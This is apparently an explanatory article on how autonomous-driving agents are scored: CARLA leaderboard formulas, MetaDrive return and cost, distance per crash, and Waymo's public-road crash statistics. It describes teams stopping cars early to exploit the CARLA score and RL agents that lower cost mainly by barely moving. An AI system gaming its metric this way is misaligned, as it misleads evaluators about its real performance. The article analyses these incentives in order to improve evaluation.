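The score can also mislead when no car stops early on purpose. Of the two cars that kept driving, the one trained without Town13 covered less of the route and had a worse infraction record per kilometre, yet it scored slightly higher, 1.08 to 0.96. That gap could easily be chance, because Zimmerlin and colleagues saw the scores of identical cars differ by more than a point on the official leaderboard. But even if the two scores are treated as equal, they don't reflect the other car's better driving.

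The Leaderboard multiplies route completion by the penalty factor for each route and then averages the results, so multiplying the averages in the table doesn't reproduce the driving scores. For the car trained on all towns, 68.5 × 0.04 is 2.7, but the driving score is 0.96 because this car tended to have its lowest penalty factors on the routes where it got furthest.

TF++ came second in the challenge's main track, with 5.2 points, and first, with 5.6, in a track that also supplies a detailed map. CarLLaVA had the highest score on the leaderboard, 6.9, but completed only 18.1% of its routes on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all the good entries stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Zimmerlin notes that CarLLaVA's developers acknowledged doing so in their technical report. The evidence is weaker for other entries, since a car that gets stuck by accident also completes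 little of its route.

### The normalised driving score

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the penalty factor with I, so that the score depends on how often infractions happen instead of how many there are. The normalised driving score is

normalised driving score = route completion × I

If infractions come at a steady rate, the infraction factor I stays the same however far the car goes, so the score rises linearly with distance until the end of the route. The tests also used multipliers at a fifth of their usual values (0.12 instead of 0.60 for a vehicle collision) to keep the new scores in roughly the same range as the old ones.

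Zimmerlin reports both scores for the competition version of TF++ on the practice routes. Stopping after 1 km raised its driving score from 0.70 to 4.81 but lowered its normalised score from 5.02 to 0.98. The normalised score also separates the two cars in the table above that did not stop early. The one trained on all towns scores 4.94 and the one trained without Town13 scores 2.12, which matches their order on route completion and infractions per kilometre.

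However, the straight line depends on the steady rate. Suppose a car drives the first half of a 10 km route cleanly and would hit five vehicles in the second half. It scores 50 if it stops at the halfway point. If it finishes, it scores 77 with the original multipliers but 35 with the reduced ones. Under the reduced ones, a team that knew where the difficult stretch began could still gain by stopping before it.

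Dividing by distance also makes the score unsuitable for very short routes. A car that completes a 150-metre route but collides with one vehicle has a rate of 6.7 collisions per kilometre, so it scores 3 points out of 100, even with the original multiplier.

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) used the normalised score only for long routes. PlanT 2.0 is another driver that imitates PDM-Lite, and it receives the positions of nearby objects instead of camera images. On the 20 long practice routes, its normalised score was 28.6 to PDM-Lite's 61.6, although both completed just over 90% of the distance. On easier routes of about 1.5 km, the paper used the official driving score, and PlanT 2.0 was slightly ahead, at 74.7 to 73. The paper attributes the difference between the two sets of results mainly to the harder scenarios on the long routes.

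### The 2025 formula

In March 2025, the CARLA team changed the official score. They wrote that entrants' goal had become "to find out the best possible moment to stop" rather than to complete the route. They called this contrary to the spirit of the competition and advised against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

The new penalty factor is

1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × count)

where the sum runs over all types of infraction. One vehicle collision gives 1 / 1.7, or 0.59, close to the old 0.60. The two versions treat the first infraction of any type almost identically but differ more and more as infractions accumulate. Five vehicle collisions leave a factor of 0.22 instead of 0.08.

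If a car commits n infractions per route at a steady rate, each with coefficient c, its score after completing a fraction x of the route is 100x / (1 + cnx). This always rises with x, so the car scores highest by finishing the route. The table compares the formulas for cars with 5 and 17 vehicle collisions per route. The 17 is TF++'s infraction rate on a 10.3 km route, if we treat all its infractions as vehicle collisions.

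| Share of route driven | 5 collisions, version 2.0 | 5 collisions, version 2.1 | 17 collisions, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 39% | 14.4 | 16.5 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 19.4 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 21.1 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 22.2 | 7.8 |

The new penalty factor is the reciprocal of a sum that is linear in the number of infractions, so the factor itself is not linear, although the CARLA team describes the penalty that way. A linear factor could still have rewarded stopping early. If each collision subtracted 0.2 from the factor, the car with five collisions would score 0 for finishing and 25 for stopping halfway.

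With the reciprocal, a car that has many infractions gains little by finishing its route and loses little by crashing again. The car with 17 collisions gains less than 2 points by driving the last 80% of its route. An eighteenth collision would lower its final score by 0.4 points, whereas a first collision lowers a perfect score by 41 points.

Suppose this car has already had 17 collisions and meets a stationary vehicle 90% of the way along the route. If it stops there, it scores 7.0. If it hits the vehicle, pushes past and finishes, it scores 7.4. A car with no earlier infractions would score 90 by stopping and 59 by hitting the vehicle and finishing. Under version 2.0, the collision would have cut either car's score by a third, even after counting the extra distance. The new formula therefore corrects the incentive to stop but weakens the incentive for cars with many collisions to avoid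 more.

Even good drivers still have some incentive to stop early. A car that has completed 80% of its route without a fault scores 80 if it stops there, but 59 if it finishes and hits one vehicle on the way. The proof that finishing is best does not cover this case because, like the proof for the normalised score, it assumes a steady rate of infractions.

In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) used the Town13 routes because the official test server was inactive. They applied the new formula without early stopping. TF++ scored 4.44, with 1.65 collisions per kilometre and 39% route completion. A version with an added collision-warning signal also scored 4.44, despite having 1.87 collisions per kilometre and completing only 36%. The scores may have matched because many of the extra collisions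 happened on routes that had already gone badly, where they hardly affected the score.

Published results for TF++ on these 20 routes now use several different scores. All four figures below are for versions that had not trained on Town13.

| Score used | TF++'s result |
|---|---|
| Version 2.0, driving on | 1.08 |
| Version 2.0, stopping after about 1 km | 3.73 |
| Normalised driving score | 2.12 |
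| Version 2.1, driving on | 4.44 |

The last figure comes from a separate set of runs with lower route completion, so the formula doesn't account for every difference. Still, a reader who saw only the numbers might think TF++ had become four times better.

### What happens to a slow car

Version 1.0 of the leaderboard did not penalize slow driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that the original PlanT reached expert-level scores on it while driving unnaturally slowly and ignoring pedestrians and stop signs. At such low speeds, pedestrians hardly affected the score.

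Versions 2.0 and 2.1 compare the car's speed with that of nearby traffic and, at each quarter of the route, apply a penalty that depends on how far the car falls short. A car that receives the maximum speed penalty all four times but makes no other mistakes would score as follows.

| Driver, finishing the route | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow, no other infractions | 100 | 24 | 38 |
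| Fast enough, hits one pedestrian | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast enough, hits two vehicles | 36 | 36 | 42 |
| Fast enough, hits three vehicles | 22 | 22 | 32 |

The slow car scores higher than all the others in version 1.0, but in the later versions it scores lower than a car that hits a pedestrian. The organisers' choice of coefficients produces this later ranking, which few passengers or pedestrians would agree with. This is the worst case for the slow car, and the penalty shrinks as the speed gap narrows. PDM-Lite drives at 72% of the speed limit on a clear road, which Zimmerlin reports is fast enough to avoid the penalty.

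The speed penalty did not discourage early stopping. A car's speed is checked only when it completes each quarter of its route, so a car that parks 1.5 km into a 10 km route never reaches the first check at 2.5 km.

Two other rules affect cars that wait. Some scenarios can block a car indefinitely, for example with a stream of traffic that never leaves a gap. After four minutes, the simulator clears the way and applies the timeout penalty. This lowers the score less than hitting a vehicle to get through (a multiplier of 0.70 instead of 0.60 in version 2.0), so the car does better to wait. A car that takes no action for 180 seconds triggers the blocked-agent shutdown but keeps the points it has earned. The teams that stopped on purpose collected their scores this way.

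### Short routes and all-or-nothing success

Another remedy is to make routes so short that stopping early can't raise the score. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *Bench2Drive*, a test of 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 traffic situations, such as merging or passing a parked car. They objected to long routes because a few infractions can change the score so much. In their example, a car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two.

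Route length alone has a very large effect on version 2.0's score. The table varies only the route length for a car with TF++'s estimated infraction rate, an I of 0.43 per kilometre.

| Route length | Score for finishing | Best place to stop | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 88 | The end | 88 |
| 1.5 km | 28 | 79% of the route | 29 |
| 10.3 km | 0.02 | 11% of the route | 4.2 |

TF++ scored 84 on Bench2Drive, but it had trained in the towns used for that test. Koran and colleagues add that the test's short drives don't show whether a car can plan over a long route.

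Short routes also make it hard to judge speed. When Zimmerlin and colleagues cut the long Town13 routes into short ones, they left out the minimum-speed penalty because its calculation doesn't suit short routes.

Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes on which the car arrives in time without any infraction. A car that stops early fails the route, and so does one that finishes after a crash. The measure ignores severity, so running a stop sign counts the same as hitting a pedestrian. It also works only on short routes. A car with 1.65 random collisions per kilometre would drive 150 metres without a collision about 78% of the time, but would almost never drive 10 km without one.

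The success rate and the driving score can rank agents in opposite orders. In Jia and colleagues' results from June 2024, VAD had a higher driving score than TCP-traj (39.4 versus 36.8) but succeeded on only 10% of routes, compared with 27% for TCP-traj. The driving score gives credit for unfinished and imperfect drives, so VAD could score higher while completing far fewer routes without a fault.

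## Counting crashes apart from reward: the MetaDrive simulator

Total episode reward and CARLA's driving score both combine progress and crashes into a single number. Researchers can keep two totals for each drive: the return, which measures progress, and the cost, which measures harm. A reader can then see, for example, that one car earned 300 points at a cost of 2 while another earned 290 at a cost of 0, and decide which is better.

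Ray, Achiam and Amodei helped establish this convention in 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of OpenAI simulations in which robots pursue goals among hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger benchmark of the same kind. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) used the same two totals in a driving simulator that builds its roads from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts.

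### What earns reward and what adds cost

MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* gives the default rules and the code behind them. The simulator's standard and safety versions differ in what happens after a collision.

| Event | Reward for that step | Cost for that step | Ends a standard drive? | Ends a safety drive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving forward | 1 per metre, plus up to 0.1 for speed | 0 | No | No |
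| Arriving | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving the road | −5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Hitting a vehicle | −5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Hitting an object, such as a traffic cone | −5 | 1 | Yes | No |

Like Roach's speed term, the speed bonus adds up to the same total over a given distance at any steady speed, so a fast car earns no more than a slow one if both arrive before the time limit. The return is therefore close to the number of metres driven, minus any penalties.

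In MetaDrive's safety version, the car keeps driving after a collision. The developers wanted to study driving in extremely dangerous surroundings, and ending the episode at every crash would have made training too hard. The simulator adds 1 to the cost at every step with contact, so a car that scrapes along another for ten steps has a cost of 10. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) describes the cost as the average number of crashes per episode, but the cost equals the number of crashes only if each crash lasts a single step.

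The documentation also lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the printed cost function never checks for this. Anyone who adds pedestrians should check that the simulator counts collisions with them.

### How training puts a price on a crash

With two totals, researchers can state the task as a constrained problem:

maximise J_R(policy) subject to J_C(policy) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost per drive, and d is the upper limit that researchers choose for J_C. They don't have to decide how many points a crash should subtract from the reward.

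A common way to train such an agent uses a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which is the current price of one unit of cost in reward points. The algorithm drives a batch of episodes and averages their cost. If the average is above d, it raises λ, and if the average is below d, it lowers λ, though never below zero. It then adjusts the policy to increase return minus λ times cost, and drives another batch. In its simplest form, the update is

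new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose d is 1, λ is 2 and η is 0.5. If the agent averages a cost of 3, λ rises to 3. If the next batch averages 0.6, λ falls to 2.8.

The limit is a target for training, and the finished driver may still exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, updated λ with a method that adjusts its own step size. In the first round, one run exceeded the limit by about 45 and another by about 150, yet λ rose by the same small amount in both, from 0.001 to 0.036. After a million training steps, the average cost in each of their MetaDrive tests was still at least three times the limit of 25.

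### Seven methods on the same roads

Li and colleagues compared seven methods in the safety version, on maps the agents hadn't seen in training. Two use SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns repeatedly from stored driving steps, and two use PPO. "Fixed price" means the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward during training, and "multiplier" means the algorithm adjusted λ to meet a limit of 1. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) aims for the same limit by restricting each policy update. The last two methods learned only from recorded human driving.

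In the table, success means reaching the destination, with or without collisions. The last column shows cost divided by return, and 100 points correspond to roughly 100 metres.

| Method | Return | Cost per drive | Success rate | Cost per 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed price | 327 ± 7 | 3.38 ± 0.60 | 80% | 1.0 |
| SAC, multiplier | 324 ± 14 | 1.90 ± 0.44 | 71% | 0.6 |
| PPO, multiplier | 270 ± 23 | 1.82 ± 0.33 | 48% | 0.7 |
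| PPO, fixed price | 197 ± 16 | 3.33 ± 0.68 | 21% | 1.7 |
| CPO | 194 ± 109 | 1.71 ± 1.02 | 21% | 0.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning, from human drives | 156 ± 32 | 6.82 ± 5.10 | 11% | 4.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, from human drives | 102 ± 16 | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 1% | 1.0 |

SAC with a fixed penalty has the highest return, but it leads SAC with a multiplier by only 2.9 points, or about three metres of driving, which is well within the variation between training runs. The multiplier version has 44% lower cost, so it is better on these two totals if one step of contact matters more than about two metres of progress. The fixed-penalty version still reaches its destination more often, which someone might reasonably value more than the lower cost.

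Behaviour cloning ranks best on cost alone, but it almost never reaches the destination. It is also the only method whose average cost meets the limit of 1, although Li and colleagues didn't train it to meet any limit. Its cost per 100 points of reward is about the same as that of SAC with a fixed penalty, so its cost per drive is low mainly because it doesn't get far.

Newer results show a similar trade-off. The table combines the SAC and PPO results in *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) with the multiplier results in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Each agent trained for a million steps in MetaDrive, but comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within one.

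| Method | Return | Cost per drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 350 | 1.00 | 73% |
| SAC, multiplier | 346 | 0.64 | 62% |
| PPO | 279 | 3.92 | 44% |
| PPO, multiplier | 222 | 0.88 | 26% |

For both algorithms, the multiplier version has a lower cost but reaches its destination less often. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* also proposes an agent, C-HAC, that learns partly from human demonstrations. C-HAC has a return of 393 and a cost of 0.16, both better than those of the other four agents, so ranking it first on these totals doesn't require weighing return against cost.

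### The same crash in both totals

The return in MetaDrive doesn't measure progress alone, because the default rules penalize a collision by 5 points and also add 1 to the cost. Li and colleagues describe the 5-point penalty as applying only at the last step of a drive, so a collision that doesn't end the drive would affect only the cost. In the documentation's code, however, the penalty replaces the normal reward at every step with contact, whether or not the drive ends there.

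This does limited damage in training. The agent faces a total penalty of about λ + 5 per unit of cost, so if the limit requires a penalty of 20, λ can settle near 15. The agent becomes more cautious than the limit requires only if a penalty below 5 would have been enough. In a table of results, though, the return already includes a judgement about how bad crashes are, which was supposed to be left to the reader.

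Tetteh and Fleming's results suggest how large the effect can be. They compared an ordinary PPO agent with a multiplier against one that also received bonus reward when an image-recognition model classified the scene as safe. A car that crashed or left the road could keep accumulating cost for hundreds of steps, because neither event ended the drive. Their paper doesn't list the crash penalty, but if we assume the default, we can add back 5 points of reward for each unit of cost.

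| Setting | Agent | Drives with cost above 100 | Mean cost | Mean return | Return with penalties added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ordinary | 14.0% | 81.0 | −307 | 98 |
| Easy | With image bonus | 32.7% | 194.7 | −845 | 129 |
| Medium | Ordinary | 26.0% | 176.4 | −794 | 88 |
| Medium | With image bonus | 28.0% | 129.9 | −543 | 107 |
| Hard | Ordinary | 31.6% | 149.8 | −653 | 96 |
| Hard | With image bonus | 19.4% | 105.1 | −468 | 58 |

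The published returns range from −845 to −307, but after the adjustment they all fall between 58 and 129, as we would expect if the penalty was 5 points and made up most of each return. Tetteh and Fleming found a correlation of −0.995 between return and cost across 36 trained agents, and suggested that agents with lower cost may have moved less. Double counting explains the correlation more simply, because each unit of cost takes 5 points off the return.

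In the published figures for the hard setting, the agent with the image bonus did better than the ordinary agent on both return and cost, but after the adjustment it earned about 40% less reward for driving. Tetteh and Fleming also found in their own check that the agent with the bonus had no cost and a return below 20 in 28.6% of its drives, which means it hardly moved, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary agent. Some of the apparent gain in safety therefore probably came from staying put. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because two sets of training runs with the same settings differed by 8 percentage points in how often cost exceeded 100.

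Researchers can largely avoid the double count by setting the crash penalties in the reward to zero. A step with a crash would then earn nothing, so the car would lose only the reward for that step's progress.

### A low cost from a short drive

A limit on cost per drive can reward stopping early, just as CARLA's old driving score did. Suppose a car steadily collects 2 units of cost per kilometre, and the limit is 1 unit per drive. If it can't drive more safely, it gets the highest return allowed on a 1 km route by parking after 500 metres, when its cost reaches the limit. Readers can spot this only if the paper reports distance or route completion beside the cost.

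Some agents trained for safety barely drive. In CARLA tests reported in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such agent lasted 9,460 steps at close to zero speed.

An agent can also move less and still crash more often. In *CurricuVLM* (2025), an agent trained with a multiplier drove at an average speed of 5.5, compared with 9.35 for an ordinary SAC agent, and completed 47% of the road instead of 68%. It crashed in 23% of its drives, compared with 18% for SAC. The two agents use different learning algorithms, so the multiplier may not be the cause. Their episode rewards were similar despite these differences in driving, at 39.6 with the multiplier and 43.3 for SAC.

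Dividing cost by distance helps but doesn't make every comparison fair. Tetteh and Fleming also tested agents on a race track from Safety-Gymnasium, where none of 1,000 test drives completed even the first of seven stages. They conclude that lower cost there largely reflected less movement. But plain PPO collected 22 times as much cost as the agent with the lowest cost while driving about 2.5 times as far, so distance alone can't explain the gap. PPO may have driven worse, but it may also have reached harder parts of the track, because the simulator places more barriers near the goals.

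### Choosing and defending the limit

Designers have to justify the limit they choose instead of the size of a crash penalty. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained one agent with a limit of 0.02 and another with a limit of 0.1. In its CARLA comparison, the agent with the stricter limit had the lowest collision rate of all the agents, and the one with the looser limit had the highest route completion, though that was only 24%. Which of the two is better depends on which limit suits the intended use.

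To interpret a cost limit, readers also need to know what ends a drive. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a collision or leaving the road ends the episode, so the cost of a drive can only be 0 or 1. An average cost of 0.1 means that 10% of drives ended that way, and a limit of 1 would allow every drive to do so. In MetaDrive's safety version, an average of 1 could come from one single-step collision per drive or from one long scrape every ten drives.

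Tetteh and Fleming used the same cost limit of 25 for 1,000-step drives in MetaDrive and 500-step drives in another simulator. In both, each step in trouble adds 1 to the cost, so the limit allows trouble for 2.5% of a full-length drive in MetaDrive and 5% in the other. Because the limit applies to the average cost across drives, an agent could meet it in MetaDrive by driving perfectly 39 times out of 40 and spending the whole fortieth drive in contact with something. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also report the share of drives with a cost above 25 and above 100.

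Finally, the constrained problem ranks agents that meet the limit by return alone. If d is 1, an agent with a return of 301 and a cost of 0.95 beats one with a return of 300 and a cost of 0.05, though most people would choose the second. A comparison therefore needs a separate rule, fixed before testing, for ranking the agents that meet the limit.

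## Distance driven between crashes as the headline figure

A limit on crashes per drive can reward a car for cutting its drives short. Measuring the distance driven per crash removes that reward, because a parked car adds no kilometres. People who have never seen a reward function can also understand a result such as one crash every 100,000 km. But the same driver can get very different results depending on the traffic, the roads and what counts as a crash.

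### What dividing by distance corrects

Two of the Highway-Env drivers change order when ranked by distance per crash instead of by drives finished without a collision. The language model Gemma3-12B finished 91 of 100 drives without a collision at 20.7 m/s, and the DQN agent with more training finished 89 at 26.8 m/s. If every crash came halfway through a 40-second drive, the language model covered 79 km in total, or 8.8 km per crash, and the DQN agent covered 101 km, or 9.2 km per crash. The DQN agent moves ahead because it drove 28% further, but the gap is too small to show which driver is safer.

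Distance driven between crashes doesn't correct for differences in the conditions each car drove in, such as the thinner traffic around a slow car in this simulator. It also leaves out travel time, crash severity and who caused each crash.

Distance per crash can also make improvements hard to compare. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives this as a reason researchers recommend the inverse, crashes per mile. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash prevents a quarter of crashes, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 prevents half, yet both changes add 250,000 miles. Distance per crash is also undefined for a driver with no crashes, whose crash rate is zero.

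### A simulated policy with 3 million km between incidents

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy through self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. They used Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. One policy controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. It learned through PPO, without any recorded human driving. Training covered 1.6 billion km and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics cards.

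The reward function gives points for reaching goals, staying centred in the lane and making progress, and deducts them for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and running red lights. The simulator draws the weights of these terms at random for each agent, and each agent has access to its own weights but not anyone else's. Some agents therefore drive cautiously while others tend to run red lights, and all have to cope with neighbours they can't predict.

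Random reward weights make returns hard to compare, since two agents can lose different numbers of points for the same crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore judge the finished policy by its benchmark scores and the distance between incidents rather than by returns. They also examine the network that estimates future reward during training, but they use it to study what the agent has learned about danger, other road users and obstructions far ahead. For example, the network gives a lower value to taking a sharp corner at higher speed.

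For the long-distance test, they set every agent's weights to prioritise safety, reduced the random noise in the vehicles' movements and let the agents act more often. An agent then averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. That works out to an average speed of about 20 km/h, including stops. The simulator checks for collisions and for leaving the road, so an incident is presumably one or the other. The simulator detects contact but doesn't model the impact, and the headline figure doesn't distinguish a scrape from a violent crash.

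When incidents are this rare, software errors can account for most of them. The researchers found that most of the remaining off-road events came from thin gaps in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide. They repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and fixed the errors they found.

They compare the result with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, and one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The national figure divides all the distance driven by the number of crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to Waymo's figures for 2022, 10.5 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one for every 490,000 km. This per-vehicle figure is a fairer comparison with the distance one simulated agent drives between incidents. The policy goes about 4 times as far as the national per-crash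 figure, 6 times as far as the per-vehicle figure and 120 times as far as the San Francisco figure.

The policy's own results vary much more when the traffic changes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested it in nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses traffic recorded by Waymo. Each test drive covered less than 100 metres, which gives an upper limit on the distance per collision.

| Test | Collisions counted | Distance per collision |
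|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow, among cautious copies | All incidents | Over 3,000,000 km |
| Waymax, 44,097 drives | All 187 | Under 24 km |
| Waymax, 44,097 drives | The 5 judged avoidable and the policy's fault | Under 900 km |
| nuPlan, 1,118 drives | All 15 | Under 8 km |

Most of the gap may come from faults in the tests. In Waymax, the researchers found that 42% of collisions began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping, and 56% involved unavoidable behaviour by simulated cars, such as swerving into the policy's car. They blamed none of the nuPlan collisions on the policy. They were judging their own system, but they released videos of the failures so others could check. Even on their most favourable count for Waymax, the distance between crashes is thousands of times shorter than when the policy drives among cautious copies of itself.

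In later experiments too, agents avoided copies of themselves more easily than other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained agents with self-play for 100 billion steps. With a simple reward, they almost never hit copies of themselves, but they crashed more often with cars that followed a standard formula for human driving. The paper credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with largely solving this problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) also used varied rewards, but its agents fell short of Gigaflow's results. They relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which would matter less if every other vehicle were a careful copy.

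### Waymo's record on public roads

Waymo publishes crash rates for cars driving on public streets without a human driver. Its latest release covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars run on a system that combines several methods, and they can request help from remote staff in unusual situations, so these results don't test reinforcement learning alone.

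The table gives crashes per million miles. We worked out the number of Waymo crashes from the published differences and calculated the 95% intervals with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
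| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

A Waymo car therefore drives about 1.5 million miles between crashes in which someone is hurt, compared with about 265,000 for the human benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were only three such crashes, but even its upper end is about 85% below the benchmark.

A crash count depends heavily on how severe a collision must be to be included. Federal rules have required Waymo to report even very minor contact. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Counting these collisions would greatly shorten the distance between crashes but add little information about injuries.

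Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed studies behind these comparisons. The latest, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the study found an 85% reduction in serious injuries. An earlier paper, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% in the newest release.

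### Matching the human drivers to the same streets

A city-wide human average would be a misleading benchmark for Waymo if Waymo drove mostly in the busiest districts. Suppose a city centre has 6 injury crashes per million miles and the suburbs have 2. If people do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving there, people driving the same mix of areas would average 4.8. A Waymo rate of 4 would be 43% higher than the city-wide average but 17% lower than the average for Waymo's mix of areas.

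Waymo's method does this with real crash and mileage records. It starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, then weights the human crash rate in each small area by Waymo's share of miles there. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, for the same reason that affected the self-play comparison.

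The injury benchmark is then raised to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes never reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag benchmark has no such correction, and the reduction against it is also 82%.

Some differences between the Waymo and human data remain. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't match the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Its cars also drive some miles empty, which Waymo accepts improves its injury figures. It replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large.

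The benchmark also includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on the roads as they are now. A separate study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars with modern safety features.

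### Who hit whom

Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. The next table covers the most common types of injury crash, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
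| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Other drivers probably cause most of Waymo's rear-end crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an independent finding that driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

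Leaving out crashes that were someone else's fault would improve Waymo's record but could hide bad driving. A car that often brakes for no reason may get hit from behind without being legally at fault. Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, while a count of all crashes better measures total harm.

### An independent check

The rear-end finding comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is very close to Waymo's own.

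The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would report. They judged that a person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined across all companies, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving without a human. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been about 37%. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little driving to study. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker result in San Francisco may be due to inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

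IIHS mainly criticizes the federal reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors. IIHS President David Harkey concludes that the system isn't good enough for monitoring a large expansion. According to Streetsblog USA, Waymo welcomed the study and said it confirmed the company's earlier analyses. Waymo didn't address the missing data from other companies, which it can't supply.

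Another limit raised by analysts is that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo restricts its human benchmark to similar streets and says it will report freeways separately once it has enough miles. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results still don't show how the cars would do on rural roads or in heavy snow.

### Why miles between takeovers are weaker evidence

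Companies testing cars in California with a safety driver have had to report disengagements, which occur when the driver takes over or the software hands back control. Dividing the test miles by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement. This figure resembles distance per crash but depends heavily on how cautious the safety driver is.

Suppose a car gets into 50 worrying situations over 100,000 miles, and 5 of them would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. A cautious safety driver takes over all 50 times, for a score of 2,000 miles per disengagement. A more relaxed driver takes over 10 times, including the 5 that would have ended in a crash, for a score of 10,000. The second score is five times as high, even though the software is the same. A company could raise its score by telling its safety drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous.

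Asking what would have happened without the takeover is more useful. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators, Waymo simulated the moments after takeovers and counted the resulting collisions along with the real ones. Its car rear-ended another vehicle only once, in a simulation where the other driver had cut in and braked immediately. This method removes unnecessary takeovers from the count, but its results depend on how realistically the simulation predicts other people's reactions.

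### How many miles a death rate needs

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the amount in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a driverless car is exactly this dangerous. Its chance of a death in any one mile is F = 0.0000000109, so its chance of driving n miles without one is

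(1 − F)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as people, n has to be large enough that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

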